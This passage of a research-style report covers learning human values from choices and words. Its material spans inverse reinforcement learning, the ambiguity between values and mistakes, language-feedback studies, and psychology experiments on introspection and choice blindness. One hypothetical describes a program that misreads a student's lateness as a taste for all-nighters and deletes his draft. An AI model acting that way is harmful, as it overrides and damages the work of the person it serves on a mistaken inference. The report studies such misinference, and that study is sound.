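The last column shows each product divided by their total, 0.34. If she says the same thing again and her errors are independent, the probability that she wants salad rises to 97 percent. Both pairs predict that she chooses cake, so her choice could not distinguish between them. Her words can do so only because the helper supplied the figure of 90 percent.

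### When the helper doesn't know how reliable she is

He might prefer to learn that figure by listening to her. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to be truthful, and right 90 percent of the time, or contrary, and wrong 90 percent of the time. A truthful woman who wants salad has a 90 percent chance of saying "salad", and so does a contrary woman who wants cake. Her remark therefore leaves the probability that she wants salad at 30 percent.

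More remarks don't help. If she says "salad" ten times, the helper can be nearly certain that she is either a truthful salad-lover or a contrary cake-lover, because the other two combinations would almost never produce those answers. But the first two are equally likely to produce them, so their odds are still 30 to 70.

If he starts by giving the contrary speaker a probability of only 1 percent, ten remarks raise the probability that she wants salad to 97.7 percent. Further remarks can't raise it above that, because his starting odds were 0.30 × 0.99 for the truthful salad-lover against 0.70 × 0.01 for the contrary cake-lover.

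The choice formula has the same property for any set of options. Since β · r equals (−β) · (−r), a person with reward function r and reliability β makes every choice with the same probability as a person with −r and −β. This is the sign-reversed pair from the start of the report, in a form that allows for random error. Researchers exclude the second person by requiring β to be positive, as Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) do in *How to talk so AI will learn*. Testing the diner on facts that the helper can check has the same weakness as Armstrong's lie detector, because she may be less reliable about her wants than about facts.

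A bias in one direction is more realistic than always reporting the opposite of what one wants, and it can mislead a helper nearly as much. The diner might say "salad" 90 percent of the time when she wants salad, and 80 percent of the time when she wants cake, because salad sounds healthier. Her saying "salad" then raises the probability that she wants salad only from 30 to 33 percent. A helper who thought she was right 90 percent of the time in both cases would put that probability at 79 percent.

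### Learning a person's biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested whether a system could learn how people make mistakes instead of relying on built-in assumptions about those mistakes. They describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects to need two weeks, and finishes late. A program that accounts for people's tendency to underestimate how long work takes can infer that he wanted to finish on time. A program that attributes the delay to impatience might infer that he enjoys writing through the night, and delete his draft so that he can do it again.

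The experiments used twelve simulated people who moved around 14-by-14 grids, in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One planned perfectly, one looked only a few steps ahead, one was overconfident about where its moves would take it, and one was underconfident. Two gave too much weight to immediate rewards, but only one of these foresaw its own temptations and took detours to avoid them. The other six were noisy versions of these.

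Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner, predicting the person's moves from a map and a set of rewards. They could then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until its predictions matched what the person did.

They compared several ways of training it. One gave the system 8,000 examples of behaviour and the true rewards for 7,000 of them. Another gave it no true rewards, but started with a network that imitated a perfect planner and then adjusted the planner and the rewards together, which amounts to assuming that people are close to rational. For comparison, they trained networks on a fixed model of the person and replaced the network with an exact calculation.

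They scored each method by the true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. They also checked how often each method predicted the person's next move on new maps. The last two columns of the table are for the simulated person who planned perfectly.

| How the system modelled the person | Reward earned, average of all twelve people | Reward earned, perfect planner | Moves predicted, perfect planner |
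|---|---|---|---|
| Network fixed as a perfect planner | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Network fixed as a noisily rational planner | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Network learned from mostly known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Network learned, starting close to rational | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network learned, with no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |
| Exact calculation for a rational planner | 71.9% | 98.1% | 25.7% |

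On average, learning the biases worked better than using a fixed, wrong model. But because the network planned imperfectly, it scored about ten percentage points lower than the exact calculation when the person really was rational. The exact calculation, however, scored only 8.7 percent when the same rational person's choices became noisy.

The system that started with no assumption about rationality predicted the most moves but recovered almost nothing about the rewards. Shah and colleagues had expected trouble recovering the rewards, because joint training alone can't rule out the sign-reversed pair. The exact calculation predicted moves worst and recovered the rewards best, so a researcher who chose between these systems by how well they predicted behaviour would have chosen the one that recovered the least about what the person wanted. The exact calculation's low prediction score is partly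 due to several moves often being equally good, which means a system can infer the goal perfectly and still predict the wrong move.

These results come from simulations. Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans the same way on all similar maps, but they concede that real people may have different biases in different tasks. Schwarzer and colleagues' 2025 method, described earlier, still needs examples with known rewards. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on learning people's errors treats a person's policy as fixed over time, whereas their own 2026 method allows the person to learn.

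### Learning from comments and advice

Other researchers kept a simple view of the person and tried to get more information from language. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, recruited 104 pairs of people for a game. One player, the learner, had eight seconds per round to steer a robot to collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other, the teacher, could see each shape's value, from −10 to 10, and sent comments after each of ten rounds.

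Most rounds included comments on the learner's performance, such as "Keep it up excellent". About a third included descriptions, such as "I think Yellow is bad", and 6 percent included comments about what the learner should have done, such as "Top left would have been better".

The researchers built a program that scores how positive a comment is and identifies which features of the game it concerns. If f lists those features and w lists their rewards, the program models sentiment as f · w plus noise and adjusts w to fit the comments. Praise after a round of collecting pink squares therefore raises the estimated reward for pink squares. Another version added the conversational assumptions that a feature the teacher names without comment is good and that features the teacher leaves out are bad. A third program was a small neural network trained on the human games.

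In a new experiment, 148 people taught one program each. The basic version earned 34.7 percent of the highest possible score, and the neural network earned 35.0 percent. The version with the conversational assumptions earned 42.8 percent, close to the 44.3 percent that human learners had averaged, even though the humans could also see their running score.

The 2022 experiment by Sumers and colleagues examined how people choose what to say. Ninety-nine participants acted as mushroom guides and sent 2,772 messages to imaginary tourists. They could give an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as how good or bad blue mushrooms are. Participants preferred instructions when a tourist would visit only the patch in view, and descriptions, which remain useful elsewhere, when the tourist would go on to patches the guide couldn't see.

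A program can use this pattern to decide how far to generalise. One that took the messages literally earned an average of 0.79 on future patches. One that inferred both what the guide valued and how far ahead the guide was thinking from each message earned 0.94. Two programs with fixed assumptions about how far ahead guides think earned 0.83 and 0.91. In earlier simulations, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022) found that a listener who overestimates how far ahead a speaker is thinking can do worse than one who takes the speaker literally.

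The participants were also more honest than the theory predicted. A guide who cares only about the tourist's basket should sometimes exaggerate, for instance by saying spots are worth 2 when they are worth 1. Participants regularly chose the true statement even when exaggerating would have earned the tourist more.

Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, studied freer language in a flight-booking game. One player was assigned preferences about features such as airline, price and stops, and began by describing the best of three flights to the other player. Each later round had three new flights, and the second player could either guess which one the first would want or ask for another description. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games.

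If someone asks for "the JetBlue flight" and that flight is expensive, a program that uses only her choice may infer that she likes expensive flights, but her words suggest that she cares about the airline. Lin and colleagues model each message as a mixture of two purposes: picking out a flight and describing a preference. They tested the inferred preferences on new sets of three flights, where guessing would find the best one a third of the time. The program that combined both purposes found it 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.8 percent for a program that used only the flights people asked for and 57.8 percent for one that used only their descriptions. A program with exact information about three of the eight preferences and none about the others would have scored 60.2 percent.

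These programs had trouble with ordinary English. The neural network in the shapes game mishandled descriptions of what was bad. Language models have since become far better at this, but another limitation remains. The researchers assigned the preferences in each game, which let them check the programs' answers. A player told that pink squares are worth 8 has no hidden preference for yellow ones and nothing to be embarrassed about revealing. Lin and colleagues also assume that speakers always ask for the best flight. The experiments therefore test how well a program can recover a reward function from people who know it and are trying to convey it, but not whether the program could distinguish the diner's values from her lapses. Lin and colleagues leave people's real preferences to future work.

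### Choosing between two clips

Systems that learn from people's choices between behaviours typically show a person two short clips and ask which is better. The usual method assumes that the person compares the total reward within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) proposed that the person instead compares regret, in the technical sense of how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best possible.

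Suppose a robot has to reach a door five steps away and loses 1 point with every step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the door, and in the other it takes two steps away. The total reward in each clip is −2, so the usual method predicts that people will choose between them at random.

For a clip in which chance plays no part, Knox and colleagues define regret as

V*(start) − (rewards in the clip + V*(end)),

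where V* is the most reward that anyone could collect from a given position onwards. At the start V* is −5. The first clip ends three steps from the door, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Knox and colleagues assume that the probability of preferring the first clip is 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the second clip's regret minus the first's. With d = 4, this is 98 percent.

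When chance does affect the outcome, their full definition removes the effect of luck. A clip of someone buying a lottery ticket at bad odds has high regret even if the ticket wins. The regret people feel, however, often depends on luck, as in the earlier case of the refused bet. A system trained on this kind of preference learns how people rate decisions and needs no information about whether anyone feels sorry.

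Knox and colleagues prove that if preferences follow their regret model, unlimited preference data is enough to find a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. The usual model doesn't guarantee this. They also collected people's preferences about a grid-based driving task, and found that the regret model predicted them better than the usual model and led to better behaviour.

The proof assumes that people recognise good behaviour when they see it, and Knox and colleagues expect this assumption to fail more often when people know less about the task. If someone doesn't know that a path is a short cut, she will mark down the robot that takes it, and the system may infer that she dislikes the path. The system would still predict her next judgement correctly from this mistaken inference.

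A system that assumes the usual formula when people judge by regret also mistakes the numbers it learns for rewards. Those numbers measure how much worse each action is than the best one available. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) investigates this mistake.

### What a wrong model costs

Every model of a person is somewhat wrong, so it matters how much small errors in the model affect the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed small biases in behaviour that cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But they also showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, so a more accurate model gives a tighter bound on the error in the reward. They checked the theory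 on control tasks with simulated and human data.

The choice formula shows why a tiny difference in behaviour can matter so much. With β equal to 1, the gap between the rewards of two options is the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. A diner who chooses cake over salad 999 times in 1,000 has a gap of 6.9, and one who does so 9,999 times in 10,000 has a gap of 9.2, though their behaviour differs by less than one meal in a thousand. If the occasional salad was a waiter's mistake, the inferred strength of a diner's preference for cake depends mainly on how often the waiter makes mistakes.

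Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate studied the problem more generally in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which analyses how far a person's behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward goes wrong. They concluded in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even very mild departures can cause very large errors. For example, a designer can misjudge how much people discount the future. Suppose the diner values cake at 1 and her later health at 1.8, but counts future benefits at half their value. Health is then worth 0.9 to her at the buffet, so she takes the cake. A helper who thinks she counts them at 90 percent will conclude that her health is worth at most 1.11 to her, because otherwise she would have chosen the salad.

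A person's bias can make her preferences easier to infer if the observer knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't show her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more. An observer who knows she is over-optimistic learns which reward she wants, but one who thinks she is rational may conclude that she doesn't mind falling in.

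Hong, Bhatia and Dragan's more hopeful result also requires this kind of information. To use their bound, a designer has to know roughly how far the assumed model is from the truth. Comparing the model's predictions with behaviour isn't enough, because a designer who mistook a truthful speaker for a contrary one would find no error in the predictions. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person can end up with a worse reward function than one a designer would have written by hand.

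### Models built from interviews

Language models can now conduct long interviews, which give a system much more information than a single comment. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and used the transcripts to have a language model simulate each person. They compared how the real and simulated people answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire.

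People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers asked participants to repeat the survey two weeks later. The simulations matched people's original answers 85 percent as accurately as the people themselves did on the retest. Park and colleagues also tested the simulations on personality questionnaires, economic games and several published experiments, so the study covers laboratory behaviour as well as opinions.

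None of these tests required the simulation to separate values from mistakes. A good simulation of the diner chooses the cake and says she wanted the salad whenever she would. It would be equally accurate whether she gives in to temptation or likes cake and enjoys sounding disciplined. Comparing the simulation with people's own repeated answers corrects for answers that change, but not for errors that people make consistently. If she always overestimates how often she eats salad, a simulation that makes the same mistake is scored as correct.

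The same limit applies beyond language models. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 comparison of methods from economics and machine learning, reports the view that IRL has had great success in predicting trajectories and guiding self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads. A self-driving car can use a prediction that another driver will pull out without any information about whether that driver is reckless or has misjudged the gap, though the difference would matter to a driving instructor.

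An interviewer could ask the diner which of her recent choices she would take back, follow up on vague answers, and raise cases she hadn't thought of. A model trained on the conversation might then predict that she will call tomorrow's cake a lapse. Even if the model is right, it has only predicted how she will judge herself, and a helper still has to decide how far to trust that judgment.

To test whether a system can separate people's values from their mistakes, researchers need cases where they know both. Shah and colleagues knew both because they set the rewards and biases of their simulated people. With real people, the nearest substitutes are other people's judgements and the person's own later opinion, which some social media companies collect through surveys and use in ranking feeds. Using either as the correct answer assumes that it is more reliable than the choice or remark it is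 meant to correct.

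## Experiments on whether people know why they choose

Some self-reports are easier to check than a statement of values. If the diner says she took the cake because of the icing, an experimenter can ice the cakes for half the guests and leave them plain for the rest. If equal numbers take cake either way, the icing probably wasn't her reason. Psychologists have run many experiments like this. The results matter to anyone who relies on people's accounts of their own rationality, because relying on them means assuming that people know roughly what led to their choices.

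### Stockings, detergents and a power saw

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) contains the best-known collection of such experiments. In each experiment, the researchers varied one feature of a situation, measured its effect by comparing groups, and asked participants whether that feature had affected them.

| What the researchers varied | What effect it had | What participants said |
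|---|---|---|
| The position of four identical pairs of stockings | People judged the right-most pair the best almost four times as often as the left-most | Virtually everyone denied that position mattered |
| Whether students had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" | The share who gave a related answer, such as "Tide" for a detergent, rose from 10% to 20% | Almost nobody mentioned the pairs unprompted, and about a third accepted the idea when asked |
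| Whether a teacher seemed warm or cold in a filmed interview | Most who saw the warm version liked his looks, mannerisms and accent, and most who saw the cold one found them irritating | They denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings |
| Whether a sad story included a passage about a baby's messy crib | None detectable | 86% of those who read the passage said it added to the story's impact |
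| Whether a power saw was running outside during a film | None detectable | 55% of those who heard it said it lowered at least one of their ratings |

People missed real influences and reported imaginary ones. They were reasonably accurate only when the film was out of focus. The poor focus also had no detectable effect on their ratings, and most of them said it had none.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may only be applying a general theory about parties, after checking that nobody she strongly dislikes was there. The main evidence is that people who had only read a description of an experiment made the same mistakes as its participants. If the diner explains choosing the cake this way, her helper could learn as much about her reasons by asking a stranger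 why people eat cake.

### What one person's answer can show

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would have an effect. They also accepted that shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the "processes" people supposedly couldn't report, and that some of their studies used the wrong statistical tests.

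The average effect also doesn't establish why any one person chose as they did. The word pairs raised the share of related answers from 10 to 20 percent, so about half the students who gave such an answer would have given it anyway. A student who said she named Tide because her mother uses it may have been right. Even if the word pair did influence her, she may also have needed to know the brand from home. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that the factor they varied was often only one of several necessary causes.

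*Telling Just What We Know*, a 2025 article on the stocking study, argues that sceptical readings of the study are wrong about what introspection is supposed to reveal. One could extend the point to a shopper who says the last pair looked sheerer. She may be accurately describing what she noticed without knowing that the pair's position made her notice it. A helper who wants to buy her stockings needs to know why she noticed it, because paying extra for sheerness would be a mistake if it only seemed to matter.

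### Explaining a choice one didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues complained in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that nobody was continuing this research, though people often cited it. They had already found a way to catch individuals giving false explanations. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), they showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. Each participant saw fifteen pairs and sometimes had to explain the choice while holding the chosen picture. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected picture instead.

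Participants noticed only 13 percent of the switches when they happened, and at most 26 percent if we include those they claimed to have noticed when questioned afterwards. They were no better at spotting a switch between dissimilar faces than between similar ones. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have noticed such a switch if anyone had tried it.

Many then gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some reasons could apply only to the wrong face, as when someone who had chosen a blonde cited dark hair. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices. A few participants described the face they had originally picked, for instance by praising a smile when the woman in the picture they were holding looked solemn.

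The effect also occurs with tastes and smells, not only faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues had people choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly switched the contents before the participants tasted or smelled their choice again. Participants detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

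It's less clear what this shows about ordinary explanations. Johansson and colleagues suggest, as a radical reading, that people may invent their reasons even when nobody has switched the pictures. But a participant who has forgotten which of two strangers she pointed at may look at the photograph in her hand and describe what is attractive about it. She would be wrong about which face she chose, but that is little evidence of whether she could have explained the choice before the switch. The researchers also say that most people would have spotted the switches immediately if told to look for them.

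In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the face experiment to test whether better questioning helps. For some choices, an interviewer first guided participants through a careful description of how they had decided. Participants detected 80 percent of the switches involving these choices. This suggests that people can often recover more than they volunteer, though a long interview may also make the choice easier to remember.

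Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg applied the trick to moral opinions in 2012. People filled in a survey, and a hidden strip on the form then reversed the meaning of two statements before they had to defend some of their answers. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had said minutes earlier. This is more troubling for learning values from self-reports than the result with faces, because the participants were defending views on right and wrong.

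### Opinions that move with the question

Stated opinions can also change without any trickery. In a 1948 survey, just over a third of Americans agreed that the United States should admit Communist reporters and let them report the news as they saw it. When interviewers first asked whether Russia should do the same for American reporters, nearly three-quarters agreed that the United States should admit the Communist reporters. In 1983, Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig attributed this kind of shift to a norm of even-handedness and found a similar pattern in questions about trade between the United States and Japan.

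An observer could treat the first answer as true and the second as distorted, or could treat the second as more considered, because the earlier question might have reminded people of a principle they hold. The experiment shows that the order of the questions affects the answers, but the observer still has to judge which order to trust.

People also make general claims about how rational they are, and they tend to overrate themselves. Irene Scopelliti and colleagues (2015) gave people descriptions of common biases and asked how prone they and the average American were to each. Most people rated themselves as less biased than average, which psychologists call the *bias blind spot*. This blind spot was distinct from intelligence and decision-making ability, so a helper can't assume that clever people are free of it. People with a larger blind spot were also more likely to ignore advice.

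Such comparisons show that people as a group judge themselves too favorably, but they don't identify which people do, since some really are less biased than average. A helper could correct for the group's tendency by assuming that everyone's account of their own planner is somewhat flattering. He would then unfairly discount the diner's account if she is one of the exceptions, and her insisting that she is would do little to help him tell.

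### Reporting thoughts as they happen

Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of a report depends on what people are asked and when. People can say what they are currently paying attention to. For example, someone adding 37 and 48 in her head can say "fifteen, carry the one" as she does it. If a researcher later asks her why she is good at arithmetic, she has to come up with a theory. On this view, the stocking shoppers failed to mention position because they had never thought about it.

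The usual method is to ask people to think aloud during a task without explaining themselves. One worry is that talking changes how they think. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance. Asking people to explain or describe their thoughts usually improved their performance, which is a problem for an observer who wants to know how they normally think.

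Transcribing and coding such recordings takes so much work that most studies have been small. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (2025), Daniel Wurgaft, Ben Prystawski and colleagues used software for both tasks. They recorded 640 people playing a game where players combine four numbers to make 24. A program turned each transcript into a map of the steps the player had tried, including dead ends. These maps agreed moderately well with those made by human coders.

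At the buffet, the diner might think aloud, "That looks good. I did say salad. Oh, go on." This would be better evidence than an explanation an hour later, because she would not yet have a choice to justify. It would show that she was thinking of salad when she took the cake, but not whether she thought of it because she values her health or because her sister nags her about it. Having to narrate her thoughts to a stranger may also lead her to choose the salad, whereas players of the arithmetic game have little reason to censor themselves.

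### Comparing reported weights with fitted ones

Most of the experiments so far looked for mistakes about influences that people had little reason to notice. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris and colleagues (2025) asked whether people know how they weigh features in plain view. Each participant made 100 choices, either between two imaginary homes to rent or between two real films whose trailers they might watch. A table listed nine attributes of each option. Participants knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

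The researchers needed a true weight to compare with each report, and they estimated it from the choices. In the simplest version of their model, each attribute has a value x between 0 and 1 and a weight w between −1 and 1. An option's total value is V = Σ w · x, and the probability of choosing home A over home B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(V_A − V_B))),

where β again measures how reliably the person picks the better option.

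Suppose home A scores 0.8 for size and 0.3 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.4 and 0.9. A renter who gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20 values A at 0.66 and B at 0.48. If β is 10, she chooses A about 86 percent of the time. If she gave each attribute a weight of 0.5, she would choose A only 27 percent of the time. Telling these possibilities apart takes more than one choice, so a computer uses a hundred choices between different homes and searches for the weights that make all of them together most probable. The researchers also fitted versions with shortcuts, such as judging homes by a single attribute, and averaged the results, with versions that explained the choices better counting for more.

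Participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. They also paid other people to watch the same choices and guess the weights.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
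| The same, for people who used more than one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for the paid observers | about 0.63 | not tested | about 0.32 |
| Share who correctly reported all their short cuts (17% by chance) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes, and none of them guessed above 0.80. Their prediction for the short cuts, 36 percent, was almost exactly right.

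Nisbett and Wilson could accept part of this, since they expected people to report causes accurately when the causes are obvious and plausible, as rent and floor space are. They would find it harder to explain why people did better than observers who had seen every choice and had money at stake, because they had argued that people know no more about their own reasons than outsiders do. Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most likely explanation, though they can't rule out that people relied on things they already knew about themselves, such as hating small homes.

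Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the researchers' measures reliably predicted who would do well. People who described themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, a 2025 article on introspection training, suggests that people often report badly because they aren't paying attention to what is happening in their minds, just as viewers of a basketball game can miss a gorilla walking through it. It proposes training people's attention and then checking whether their reported weights come closer to the fitted ones.

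### What a fitted weight measures

The fitted weights depend on the assumed planner, which is again noisy rationality, with β kept positive to exclude the sign-reversed pair. The researchers also assumed that people kept the same weights throughout and that attributes didn't interact, so that a big kitchen is worth as much in a small home as in a large one. They recovered the weights of simulated people almost perfectly, but those simulated people chose in the way the model assumes.

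More importantly, a fitted weight measures how much an attribute influenced the choices, whether or not the person thinks it should have. Suppose the tempted diner chooses between a dessert and a salad a hundred times, and usually picks the dessert because it is sweet. The method will give sweetness a large positive weight. She will then count as accurate if she reports that sweetness decided most of her choices, but inaccurate if she says that she cares mainly about her health, even if that is a true account of her values.

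The wording of the question makes this harder to resolve. Morris and colleagues asked how much participants had "cared about" each attribute, on a scale that ended at "It completely determined my choices". When people choose between imaginary homes, what they care about is usually also what influences their choices. But the two differ for anyone who gives in to temptation, and that person could reasonably answer the question by reporting either one.

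The homes were also imaginary, and the researchers excluded participants whose reports about which values they preferred were incoherent. This was a sensible way to remove inattentive people, but it may also have removed some who were bad at reporting. The researchers consider their accuracy figures lower bounds, because any error in their model would normally make the reports look less accurate. This is plausible if the model errs at random. But if people describe their choices with the same simple picture of fixed weights that the model uses, their reports could match the model more closely than either matches how they actually chose.

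### Predicting regret

Regret is harder to check than a cause because nobody else can feel it, but researchers can compare the regret people expect with the regret they later report. In *Looking forward to looking backward* (2004), Gilbert, Morewedge and colleagues report that subway passengers expected to feel much more regret if they just missed a train than if they missed it by a wide margin, but those who just missed it reported no more regret than the others. The researchers found the same pattern in a contest in which students guessed the order of household products by price. They suggest that people are better at avoiding self-blame than they realise, and so may pay to avoid regrets they would never have felt.

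In *Feeling more regret than I would have imagined*, Fernandez-Duque and Landers (2008) noted that the losing contestants had received a consolation prize, which might have reduced their regret. They ran a similar contest without one. Students who narrowly lost reported an average regret of 146 on a scale from 0 to 225, while those who only imagined a narrow loss put it at 104. Afterwards, everyone played a card game in which they could stop or risk their winnings on one more card. Of those who had actually lost narrowly, 78 percent stopped, compared with 33 percent of those who had imagined it.

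The card game is valuable because it doesn't rely on anyone's description of a feeling. But the result depends partly on whom the researchers left out. They excluded twelve of the thirty students in the narrow-loss group, who said they hadn't believed some part of the set-up and whose reported regret averaged only 95. Including them would lower the group's average to about 125, which is still above the imagined figure, but the gap would be half as large.

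Sevdalis and Harvey (2007), in *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect*, found that people overestimated how much regret they would feel after an unexpected failure in a negotiation. But people slightly underestimated their regret when their coursework received better marks than they had expected, so no single correction would fix all these predictions.

These errors don't directly undermine Armstrong's proposal to treat expressions of regret as true, since that concerns what people say after the event. They are more of a problem for his one-step hypotheticals. If we ask the diner today whether she would regret the cake tomorrow, her answer may differ from the one she would give tomorrow. The later answer is a better guide to how she will feel, but not necessarily to what she wants. She might regret the cake less than she expected because it did no harm, or because she has found a way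 to excuse it.

### Useful inventions

The psychologist Fiery Cushman accepts that people often invent their reasons, but argues in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020) that doing so is useful. In his account, a person acts, works out what beliefs and desires would have made the action sensible, and then adopts them. Much behaviour comes from instinct, habit or social custom instead of reasoning, and these can contain useful information that the person has never put into words. Inventing a reason can make that information available for planning.

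For example, a woman might avoid an alley because it makes her uneasy, and tell herself that it is dangerous. She never reasoned her way to that belief, so it is a false explanation of why she avoided the alley. But if her unease came from signs she had half noticed, such as broken locks, the belief is probably true. She can now warn a visitor, which she couldn't have done with a vague feeling.

Cushman compares this to inverse reinforcement learning, with the diner observing her own behaviour. Like any such observer, she needs an assumption about the planner, and when she rationalises, she assumes that what she did made sense. Applied to the cake, this assumption leads her to conclude that she values treats. That conclusion is useful if her appetite reflects a need she hadn't recognised. If eating the cake was a lapse, she has treated a fault in her planner as a value, and will sincerely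 report that value from then on.

In a commentary on the article, the philosopher Jake Quilty-Dunn argues that rationalisation is irrational and self-serving, even if it is useful. People who have done something foolish or unkind want to keep thinking well of themselves, and a flattering reason lets them do so. Believing it may keep them cheerful and motivated even if they learn nothing true about the world or themselves.

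A later choice-blindness experiment supports part of this criticism. In 2014, Johansson, Hall and colleagues had people choose between the same pairs of faces again. Those who had unknowingly accepted a face they had rejected as their own choice became more likely to choose it the second time. They had adopted a preference to explain a choice the experimenter had made for them, so the information had not come from their own instincts or habits. Cushman can reply that a process can be useful overall even if conjuring tricks can make it go wrong. That seems fair, but a salesman or a persuasive machine could exploit the same weakness far more often than a psychologist does.

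### Stories that guide a choice

*Conviction Narrative Theory*, by Samuel Johnson, Avri Bilovich and David Tuckett (2023), is about stories that people use to make choices, whereas Cushman is concerned with stories they make up after acting. The theory applies when people can't list everything that might happen or put probabilities on it, as when they choose a career or invest in a new industry. According to the theory, people adopt a story that seems to explain the situation, use it to imagine what will happen if they act, and choose based on how they feel about that future. Some of the evidence comes from interviews in which fund managers explained their investments, often with stories about why a company would do well.

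If the theory is right, knowing someone's story can prevent a mistaken inference about her values. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 70 percent chance that a company's profits rose because customers love its product, and a 30 percent chance that the cause was a one-off sale. Buying shares would gain her 10 in the first case and lose her 30 in the second, for an average loss of 2. She buys anyway, because once she has settled on the first story she stops considering the second. An observer who assumes that she weighed both possibilities will conclude that a loss of 30 feels no worse to her than a loss of about 23. But she may hate losing money as much as anyone, and an observer who knew her story could tell that the problem lies in her planner.

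Critics have questioned whether the theory defines "narrative" precisely enough to test, since almost any thought about causes and consequences could count as one. Others think models based on probability could explain the same behaviour, for example by assuming that people can consider only a few possibilities at once. The interviews also have the weakness that Nisbett and Wilson identified. A fund manager who describes his reasoning months after a purchase may be giving the story that persuaded him or one he has since put together for his clients. Recording people's stories before they choose would help separate the two.

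### Causes, feelings and values

The diner could say that she took the cake because it was close to her, that she felt ashamed afterwards, and that she would rather be someone who eats salad. The experiments are most informative about the first statement, which is about what caused her choice. An experimenter can test such a statement by moving the cake or, when choices are simple and explicit, by comparing the statement with a weight fitted to the person's choices. Choice blindness experiments test these statements less directly, because their results also depend on whether people remember what they chose.

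The studies of regret mostly compare one report of a feeling with another, so they can show that she predicts her shame badly, but not that she is wrong about it while she feels it. What she does next, like the students' caution with the last card, offers a partial check on her report of the shame.

Her wish to be someone who eats salad is a report of a value, and none of these experiments had a correct answer to check such a report against. The reversed moral survey and the studies of question order show that people can be led to abandon or adopt such statements, which is a reason to ask more than once and in different ways, but they don't show which answer was right. Morris and colleagues came closest to asking about the difference between how people choose and how they would like to choose, because they also had participants rate how one *should* choose between the homes. They left those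 ratings out of their published analysis.

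## Studies of whether observers agree about other people's values and mistakes

A person's account of her values can also be compared with other people's judgments of her. People often agree about what someone else wants and where she went wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. In *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong explains this agreement by saying that people use broadly similar models to interpret themselves and others.

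By Theorem 1, anyone who confidently names one compatible pair is making a normative assumption, even if nobody else makes the same one. A designer who wants a system to learn that assumption from the public also needs people to agree on it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe this agreement as a common observation, but experiments can measure it.

### A walk past the donut store

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) compared a program's inferences about what someone wants with people's inferences from the same behaviour. Both were based on a figure's movements around a simple map with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. In one episode, the figure takes the shortest route towards the cafe but stops at a donut store on the way and eats there instead. In another, the figure reaches the cafe by a longer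 route that avoids this store.

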